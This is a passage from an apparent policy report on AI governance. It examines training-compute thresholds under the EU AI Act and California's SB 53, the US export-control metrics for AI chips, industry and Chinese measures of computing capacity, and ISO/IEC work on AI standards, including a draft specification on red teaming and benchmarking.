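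A teacher model that its developer never sells might also fall outside the rules. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service, but it is debatable whether training a student model for sale is such a process.

Developers also release several versions of one underlying model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later fine-tuning adds to the compute total and can take a model over the threshold long after release. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that a developer report only the best version in a period such as six months. It justifies this by the cost of assessing every variant, which its members would otherwise have to pay. The proposal would also let the developer choose what "best" means, and a version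 that does worse on general tests may be better at something dangerous.

The Commission's choices about how to count compute show little sign of industry capture. It agrees with the Forum on precision and recomputation, where the technical case is strong, but its treatment of synthetic data is stricter than anything in the Forum's principles. SB 53 is the easiest text to exploit, because a developer near 10^26 in California can choose whichever reading suits it until a regulator or court objects.

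### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies further train models released by other developers. The European Commission considers such a company a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the heavier duties.

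The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same number of extra tokens takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones. The Commission expected few modifications to reach one third for the time being.

A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The lower figure can be much stricter than a third of the actual compute. If the original model took 5 × 10^24, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24, fifty times the fallback. Developers that keep their training compute secret therefore make compliance harder for companies that build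 on their models.

The rule also seems to leave a gap just above the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company used less than a third of the original amount, so it is not a provider, and the first company is not responsible for what the second one did. The Commission could still intervene, since it describes the one-third rule as only indicative.

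A company that modifies another company's model must use more compute to be covered as a frontier developer under SB 53 than to be covered as a provider under the EU rules. The definition that the California Department of Technology quotes counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together, so a lightly modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A firm that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to further train another company's open model could have a provider's full duties in Europe and none as a frontier developer in California.

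### Checking a declared figure

Regulators depend on developers to report their own totals. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two counting methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the model or its data.

Llama's figures illustrate the comparison. Its chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 30.8 million hours. If Meta had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a regulator with the rental records could have calculated an implied utilisation of 8 per cent. That is far too low for a well-run training job, so the regulator would have had good reason to ask more questions.

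The developer might truthfully answer that most of the hours went to discarded branches, evaluations or other work that the rules exclude. Each exclusion makes the total a better measure of the finished model but harder for an outsider to check, because rental records show how long the chips ran but not what they were used for. The European Commission asks providers to document their assumptions, which helps only if someone compares those documents with the records of the runs.

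Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder still. A developer could split the work among several clouds or use its own data centre, where no outside company keeps the records. Monitoring large clusters could help, but every country that has them would need to cooperate.

Under an unusual provision of California's law, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions. It must favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify, that are simple to apply and that tell a company early whether the law will cover it. Compute does well on simplicity and early notice, and reasonably well on verification if the state can get the chip records.

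### Whether compute still tracks capability

The arguments for using compute are practical. It can be estimated before there is a model to test, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. Erben and colleagues judge that every other available measure does worse on these points. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer capability thresholds once they are ready.

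Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If progress halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 10^25 after three years and four months. A dangerous ability could then appear in models trained with too little compute to be covered by the law. Developers also keep using more compute, so a growing number of unremarkable models exceed the threshold. Raising it would exclude some of these models, but it would also exclude more models with dangerous abilities.

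The right response depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues would use it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and would move it as the frontier moves. A moving threshold suits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It works less well for a law against specific harms, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, though defences may improve in the meantime.

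A more basic difficulty is that the thresholds don't count inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 140 billion operations for each token it generates. A user can have it generate 10,000 or 10 million tokens of reasoning about a problem, and the longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails. The training total is 6.3 × 10^24 operations in both cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that companies now combine several models with other software, so the resulting system's abilities and risks come partly from components that the count leaves out.

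Training has also become harder to separate from use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to the results, so much of the computation goes into generating attempts. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. A rule that counts only operations that directly update parameters might leave out most of the computation in reinforcement learning, which is a reason to prefer the Commission's broader formula. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between capability and compute in the main training run has weakened.

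Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies rather than individual models. This avoids most of the counting problems, because a company's spending doesn't fall when it distils a model or uses more compute for each answer. But it could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. In June 2025, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed using capability tests, the number of users and the level of risk alongside compute, as Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* explains. SB 53 instead combined compute with revenue, which is simpler to apply but doesn't measure what a model can do.

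In November 2026 a panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of the thresholds measures this compute. The disclosures would cover some of the agent-run research that the European rules may exclude.

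Despite these objections, a compute threshold can still be useful as a trigger for closer inspection. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below it is a more serious error. The Commission's power to designate such models is only a partial remedy, because someone must first notice the danger without the notification that the threshold would have produced.

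### The dispute over 10^25

The EU's 10^25 threshold dates from negotiations in 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, well above the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not yet committed to doing so. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and add other indicators, such as test scores, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan, since a training run takes months to prepare.

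In the United States, the argument is over whether to lower the threshold. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in June that federal law cover companies that develop models above 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, and a spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

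David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the proposed 10^25-FLOP threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 100 times more compute, roughly 10^27 FLOPs, and that the threshold would burden smaller firms and independent developers with costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb. In effect, he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

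At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, though a hobbyist could not, so a threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would cover companies much smaller than Anthropic.

The June proposal has a second condition besides compute, which EconoTimes omits from its account of Sacks's argument. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. If the bill keeps both conditions, the charge that it would regulate small firms directly is wrong. They might still pay indirectly if large developers raised prices to cover compliance costs. Sacks's objection fits the European threshold better, since the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25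 whatever the size of the company.

Anthropic's proposed financial test also covers some companies that would face lighter requirements under California's SB 53. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but earns little would meet Anthropic's spending test, but it is not a "large frontier developer" under SB 53, whose financial test is based only on revenue.

Anthropic based this scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It added that the amount may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

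The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 changes which developers a law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that rules for frontier AI have converged in their general approach but still differ in scope, including the size of the models they cover. This kind of difference creates fairly little extra work for developers, because a company that records its main run, fine-tuning, synthetic data and discarded work separately can add up whichever items a regulator asks for, without training or testing anything twice.

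Congress could also narrow the gap without any agreement with Europe. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have to consider recommending the same number to the state legislature, which would decide whether to change the law.

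## Rating chips and data centres: export-control formulas, industry benchmarks and Chinese measures

Compute thresholds apply to models, but American export controls apply earlier, to chips, and determine which ones a company may sell to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, needed a number that exporters could calculate from a chip's datasheet.

### The American formula

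That number is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. An exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the peak speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value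 counts.

TPP weights a chip's speed by bit length, whereas the convention for training compute ignores bit length. The weighting stops a chip's rating from doubling just because its maker quotes a speed for shorter numbers. It works less well at 4 bits. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its 4-bit TPP is one and a half times its 8-bit TPP.

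The first version of the formula, from October 2022, multiplied bits by operations but did not clearly define an operation. Exporters complained that they could calculate the result in several ways, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the formula with TPP. The current text also excludes gains from "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA lists the A100's 16-bit speed as 312 trillion operations per second, or 624 trillion with sparsity. Without the exclusion, the chip's rating would depend on which figure the exporter picked.

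A second test, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The area includes only logic made with the non-planar transistors of modern manufacturing processes. The bureau added this test to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of about 2,500, well below 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, because performance and area would both have halved.

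| Class of data-centre chip | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, fall outside both classes if their TPP is below 4,800.

### Chips built to fit the limits

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the processing limit and a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 had exactly that transfer rate. Nvidia cut it to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reports. The A800 kept the A100's 16-bit processing speed. In 2023 the bureau dropped the data-transfer condition, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor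 And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), and the A800 then needed a licence too.

Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, a slower relative of the H100.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

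The A100 is just above both upper limits, and the H20 is just below both lower limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Its density is low because it has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP on the same area of silicon.

A chip is also easy to misrate when a source omits the precision of its speed. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* does this for the H20, giving only 296 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, that would mean a TPP of 4,736, and the chip would need a licence. But CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)* lists 148 trillion at 16 bits, so 296 trillion must be the 8-bit speed, and the TPP is 2,368. The density of 2.9 that Appuals reports fits only this lower TPP.

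Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia already had samples of the H20, before the new limits took effect on 17 November. When Nvidia designs to a limit, the best chip on sale in China will tend to fall just under whatever threshold the bureau sets. This is not regulatory capture, since Nvidia changed its chip and not the rule.

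Keeping a chip under the export-control threshold did not guarantee sales. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then said three months later that it would approve licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, which IFP says was ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

### The rules in late 2026

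In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on exporting stronger chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its stored data) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the limit appears to have been drawn around existing products.

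The exporter also had to show that shipments to China would not exceed half of the product's US sales. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment to confirm the TPP and other figures. TPP is a theoretical peak, and a speed test will normally give a lower figure, so the laboratory also has to check the chip's design and settings.

The bureau then rated whole data centres in a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. If a foreign data centre will not give enough information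 about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties file a report.

An H100 is rated at 15,824 TPP, so about 760 of them reach the limit of 12 million. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold. A Chinese company that stays within the limit could therefore train a model that reaches the threshold, but slowly. It could also rent from several data centres that are not linked, though training one model across them would be difficult.

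The same rule formally withdrew a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. It kept licence requirements for China and many other countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule became binding. Foreign governments whose data centres the rule covers had no vote on the 12 million figure.

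### Peak ratings and measured performance

Patel and colleagues also reported that the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, was more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models, although its TPP is far lower.

Memory explains most of this. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read the whole model from memory. This takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100, which reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, and 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, which reads 4,000. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 is about 19 per cent faster. With many users, a chip can read the model once and calculate a token for each of them, so the arithmetic begins to matter. In this simplified case, the H20 falls behind at about 45 simultaneous users. Training also depends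 more on arithmetic, so TPP is a better guide to training performance.

MLPerf, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures performance directly. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality level. Its inference tests measure how many requests a system can handle while meeting requirements for accuracy and, in some tests, response time. Entrants can change the model in the "open" division, but in the "closed" division they must all use the same one so that the results reflect the hardware and its software.

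Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own equipment and submit the results. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Intel and Dell have taken part, as have the Chinese server maker Inspur and the Chinese chip company Biren. Working groups of members agree the rules, mostly by consensus. Submitters review one another's entries before publication, and as competitors they have the expertise and the motive to find mistakes. But a company that expects a poor result can stay away, so the published results are not a fair sample of the chips on the market.

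MLPerf results also depend on software, which can improve long after a chip leaves the factory. If export rules relied on these results, a manufacturer could submit a chip with badly tuned software, get a low score and an export licence, and let the buyer improve the software later. A theoretical peak is harder to understate. But measured results are more useful to buyers. IFP notes that Huawei's chips lag further behind Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest, because their software is less reliable.

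Manufacturers can also choose flattering comparisons. Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP found that the comparison used 4-bit numbers for Blackwell and 8-bit for the H200, and left out the H200's lower price. After adjusting for such differences, IFP estimated that the two chips cost about the same for many inference tasks, and that Blackwell was up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best.

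### How China counts computing capacity

Chinese agencies publish national computing totals in exaFLOP/s, or billions of billions of operations per second, but the numerical precision of the operations they count varies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has converted its estimates to 32-bit operations. The ministry's own figure for AI computing, 788 exaFLOP/s in mid-2025, counts 16-bit operations.

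The choice of precision can greatly change a total. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, 312 trillion 16-bit operations and 624 trillion 8-bit operations. If two countries each own 100,000 A100s, one that counts at 32 bits would report 1.95 exaFLOP/s, and one that counts at 8 bits would report 62.4, or 32 times as much. Converting between precisions doesn't reliably fix this. Halving the 16-bit total of 31.2 exaFLOP/s to get a 32-bit equivalent gives 15.6, eight times what the chips can do in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

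American estimates have the same weakness. IFP calculated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. A list of chip models and quantities would let readers recalculate these totals, but governments and companies have reasons to keep such lists private.

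China has a national standard for measuring the performance of AI servers, GB/T 45087-2024, which is voluntary, as the "T" indicates. Like MLPerf, it tests systems on training and inference tasks. A Chinese manufacturer can submit the same server to both tests, so separate benchmarks require some extra engineering work but do not keep it out of a market. A buyer comparing a Chinese server with an American one may still find that the two were not run on the same test.

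### Rival links between AI chips

Large models need many chips working together, and the links between them require interface standards. Nvidia's link, NVLink, was almost ten times as fast on the A100 as the general-purpose connection of the time, according to NVIDIA (2020). With switches added, all the chips in a server could work as one large processor.

For years NVLink was largely closed to other companies' AI chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others backed an open alternative, UALink, whose first specification came out in April 2025 and supports up to 1,024 linked chips. A month later Nvidia announced that it would license NVLink for use with some other companies' processors. Nvidia's reluctance to open NVLink fits Katz and Shapiro's model, since it had the larger network.

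Huawei has its own link, UnifiedBus, and published the version 2.0 specification in September 2025 so that other companies could build to it. Huawei depends heavily on good links because American restrictions since 2019 have kept it from the best foreign chip factories, and it makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

There are only partial signs of a split between American and Chinese blocs. The contest between NVLink and UALink is mainly between American companies, and China's Alibaba has had a seat on UALink's board. Chinese firms have not united behind UnifiedBus either, since Tencent and China Mobile have each promoted other designs. But American export controls and Chinese import bans both limit how much Nvidia equipment Chinese data centres can install. If these limits continue, those data centres will have less and less reason to use NVLink, whatever its technical merits.

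There is also less pressure to agree on a single standard for links between AI chips than there was for mobile phones. Travellers wanted their phones to work on foreign networks, but chip links stay inside the data centre, and a customer using a model over the internet cannot tell which standard they follow. Incompatibility instead affects the data centre's owner, who cannot easily add another manufacturer's chips to the same cluster. Two or three standards could therefore coexist for much longer than GSM and CDMA did.

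## International AI standards at ISO and IEC

A regulator who wants to rely on a foreign safety test needs to know how the laboratory ran it. The main international forum for agreeing on how to run such tests is SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. Most of its published standards cover management, vocabulary and data, and its work on testing language models is at an early stage.

### Who takes part in SC 42

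SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its chair, Wael William Diab, and its secretariat, ANSI, are both from the US. ISO lists Diab's term as running to the end of 2027.

An early presentation by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 named 22 participating countries and counted 14 observers. The participants included the US, China, Russia and India, but no country in Africa or Latin America. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members and 26 observers, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Roughly 25 of these 75 members were developing countries, so most developing countries still do not belong to the committee.

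Five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computing methods. Six joint groups with other committees cover subjects such as health, finance and functional safety. Both convenors of the testing group, which works with the software engineering subcommittee, come from the British standards body, BSI. Of the 15 convenors in the business plan, 13 are from rich countries, one is from China and one is from South Africa.

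The national bodies have appointed more than 800 experts. When the committee was new, ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited Americans to take part. ISO and IEC do not pay the experts, so their employers or clients usually do.

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 AI standards experts and found that the money and time required keep out civil society groups, small companies and people from poorer countries. One interviewee said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. The 80-hour figure was one person's impression, though ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* repeats it as a general fact about Big Tech staff. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable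 in the process.

Some frontier developers are absent for a different reason. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent and had little incentive to learn the procedures. A chatbot works without an ISO standard, whereas a phone maker that stayed out of 3GPP risked building phones that would not connect.

Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which gives them access to documents but no vote. ISO lists 28, among them the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks. The list does not include the Frontier Model Forum or any national AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models). Staff from these organisations could still take part through national delegations.

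### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The management system that ISO/IEC 42001 requires includes a risk management framework and a policy for responsible use, as OIML's *International Standards on AI* explains. (OIML is an intergovernmental organisation for the law of measurement.)

As part of that framework, an organisation must set criteria for which risks it will accept. Suppose two developers test whether their chatbots will explain how to make a poison. One accepts a harmful answer in 1 of every 100 attempts, and the other in 1 of every 100,000. Both can be certified if they have a sound procedure for setting the criterion, assess their systems against it and act on the results. The auditor examines the procedure and the records but does not run the poison test. The certificate still has some value, because a company without any procedure might never have run the test.

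Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Position* for ISO 27001, the older standard for managing information security. They argue that ISO 27001 governs how a company works, whereas AI rules must also deal with how a deployed model behaves, and that a model may respond badly to a prompt nobody tried before certification.

Two later standards supplement ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system might affect people and society. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify against 42001, so that certificates from different firms mean roughly the same thing.

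Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one of the companies using ISO/IEC 42001, but their interviewees reported low adoption of most other international AI standards. Regulation may increase their use. European standards bodies are adopting some ISO/IEC texts to support the AI Act, though they judged others inadequate for it.

### The drafts on testing and certification

The draft closest to a standard for safety evaluations is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers testing systems that use generative AI to answer text prompts. Singapore proposed it, building on testing tools from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The project began on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Its editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit (Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) gives his background).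 In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, and planned to publish it as a Technical Specification.

*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that BSI put out for comment, covers two main methods. In benchmarking, a tester runs a set of prompts and scores the answers against criteria fixed in advance. In red teaming, people or other models improvise prompts to find weaknesses. The draft will also cover how to interpret and document results.

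Its scope is narrower than the word "safety" suggests. It covers systems that take in and return text, so it seems to largely exclude agents that act through other software. It also excludes attacks that do not work through prompts, such as corrupting the training data. It names invented facts, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data as risks, which concern any business with a chatbot. It mentions misuse in general terms, but not the biological and cyber threats that worry governments most.

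According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposed specification will make results easier to reproduce and compare. But the proposal excludes numerical details such as a minimum number of prompts, which can determine what a result means. Suppose two laboratories draw prompts at random from the same large collection, and neither sees a harmful answer. At 95 per cent confidence, a laboratory that tried 100 prompts can rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, while one that tried 3,000 can rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent. Both could follow the specification and report no harmful answers. Readers could tell the results apart only if the laboratories published how many prompts they used, so the rules on documentation may matter more than the rules on method.

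MLCommons reports that two other parts of the series, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples, and that it is now contributing to 42119-8. Because it publishes a safety benchmark, AILuminate, it has an interest in how the committee defines a good benchmark. There is little sign so far that it has steered the committee in its own favour. MLCommons describes its benchmarks as open to anyone without a licence fee, and it has few ways to shut out a rival through a text that sets no numerical requirements.

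Gealy also leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Its title is broad enough to include the dangers that 42119-8 leaves out. A preliminary item lets a committee explore an idea before committing to a standard, so its members would still have to approve a full project.

The third draft, ISO/IEC 42007, is about conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard. It will offer a general framework for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. A certification scheme specifies what to check, who checks it and what evidence they need. At its October 2024 plenary, SC 42 backed a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Convenors from Switzerland and Australia lead the group. Two years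 later the text had become a Draft International Standard, and national bodies could submit comments until 3 November 2026.

This draft could make mutual recognition easier, because two countries that build their schemes on the same pattern can see more quickly what each other's certificates cover. But a high-level framework is unlikely to set a pass mark, so one country could still accept a model that the other would reject.

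### Should formal bodies standardise the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, think bodies such as ISO and IEC should keep to "trailing-edge" matters, where practice has settled. They would leave "leading-edge" work, such as detailed methods for testing the newest models, to AI safety institutes and consortia like MLCommons. A standard for shipping containers can specify the dimensions and strength a manufacturer needs, without further detail from anyone else. They argue that an AI standard cannot yet be this complete. It can require a developer to evaluate its model, but someone else has to supply and update the test.

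Besides speed, their reasons include disagreement over values, which they illustrate with a case study of fairness in language models. Under a US rule of thumb, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. One interviewee warned that applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Committees tend to avoid such conflicts by using technical language. For example, one ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

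The argument about values applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. Governments broadly agree that a model should not help someone make a biological weapon, although they may disagree about how much risk to accept. The argument about speed is stronger here, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities are newer and change faster than methods for measuring bias.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for bringing the institutes into standard-setting. They have technical staff and government authority, and they can publish for free because, unlike ISO and IEC, they do not depend on selling documents. The paper compares three groups of countries that might write standards together.

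| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten allied countries and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, possibly with those allies | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low |

It would leave safety thresholds for frontier models to the allied group. So even under this case for the institutes, SC 42 would not set the most contested numbers, and the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly over what happens to a test method once an institute has developed it.

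If the method goes into an ISO/IEC standard, 49 countries can vote on it, and a government that bases a regulation on the standard has a stronger position under trade law. But the committee must then repeat its procedures for every change. If the standard instead points to the institute's current method, the institute can update it within weeks. But a handful of governments could then change a test that other countries' laws depend on without giving those countries a vote.

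The 42119-8 project partly tests whether AI safety institutes and formal standards bodies can cooperate. Its proposal refers to the joint tests that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, and to a red teaming guide from Japan's institute. Roberts and Ziosi nevertheless found the ties between the institutes and the formal bodies weak. The people involved do overlap, since Ziosi and Gealy both co-authored *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares developers' frontier safety policies with international risk management standards.

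An American project is testing whether a formal standards body can address frontier AI directly. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to help write INCITS 5942, a framework for managing risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director endorsed the project, so developers with little presence at SC 42 may have a larger one in this American effort. They know the most about these risks, but they would also have to follow the framework. ANSI has also invited government, academia and civil society, and the outcome will depend heavily on how many of them can afford to take part.

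### Standards timetables and model releases

Roberts and Ziosi say an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. SC 42 has mostly taken longer. The table measures each project from the date a plenary approved it or agreed to put it to a ballot, based on the meeting history in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

| Document | Start | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42001, management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 2 months |
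| 42005, impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| 42006, rules for certifiers | November 2022 | July 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| 42106, overview of benchmarking | April 2023 | July 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| 42119-3, verification and validation | April 2022 | Still a final draft in February 2026 | At least 3 years 10 months |

The title page issued by ISO/IEC (2026) gives the publication date for 42106, and *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS, gives the stage of 42119-3. The count for 42001 leaves out a year of preparation, since SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019.

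SC 42 approved the benchmarking report a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. By the time the report came out, OpenAI alone had released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Because o1 reasoned at length before answering, its score could depend on how long testers let it think, which gave them a new variable to control. A detailed test method written in 2023 would therefore have needed at least one revision before publication.

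Management standards stay useful for longer because a requirement to assess risks does not depend on the type of model. SC 42 began work on ISO/IEC 42001 two years before ChatGPT appeared, and companies still use it. This supports Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour.

If 42119-8 takes as long as the benchmarking report did, it will appear in December 2028. Even if it takes only 18 months, it will not appear until March 2027. The institutes, by contrast, ran two joint exercises within about three months. Given the standard's slow pace, the drafters' decision to leave out numbers looks more sensible, since numbers would go out of date first, but it means an institute or regulator will have to supply them.

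ISO and IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes are still slow compared with AI development and give other members less chance to scrutinise a company's text. Wider participation can also cause delays. Some interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

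### The ITU's benchmark standard

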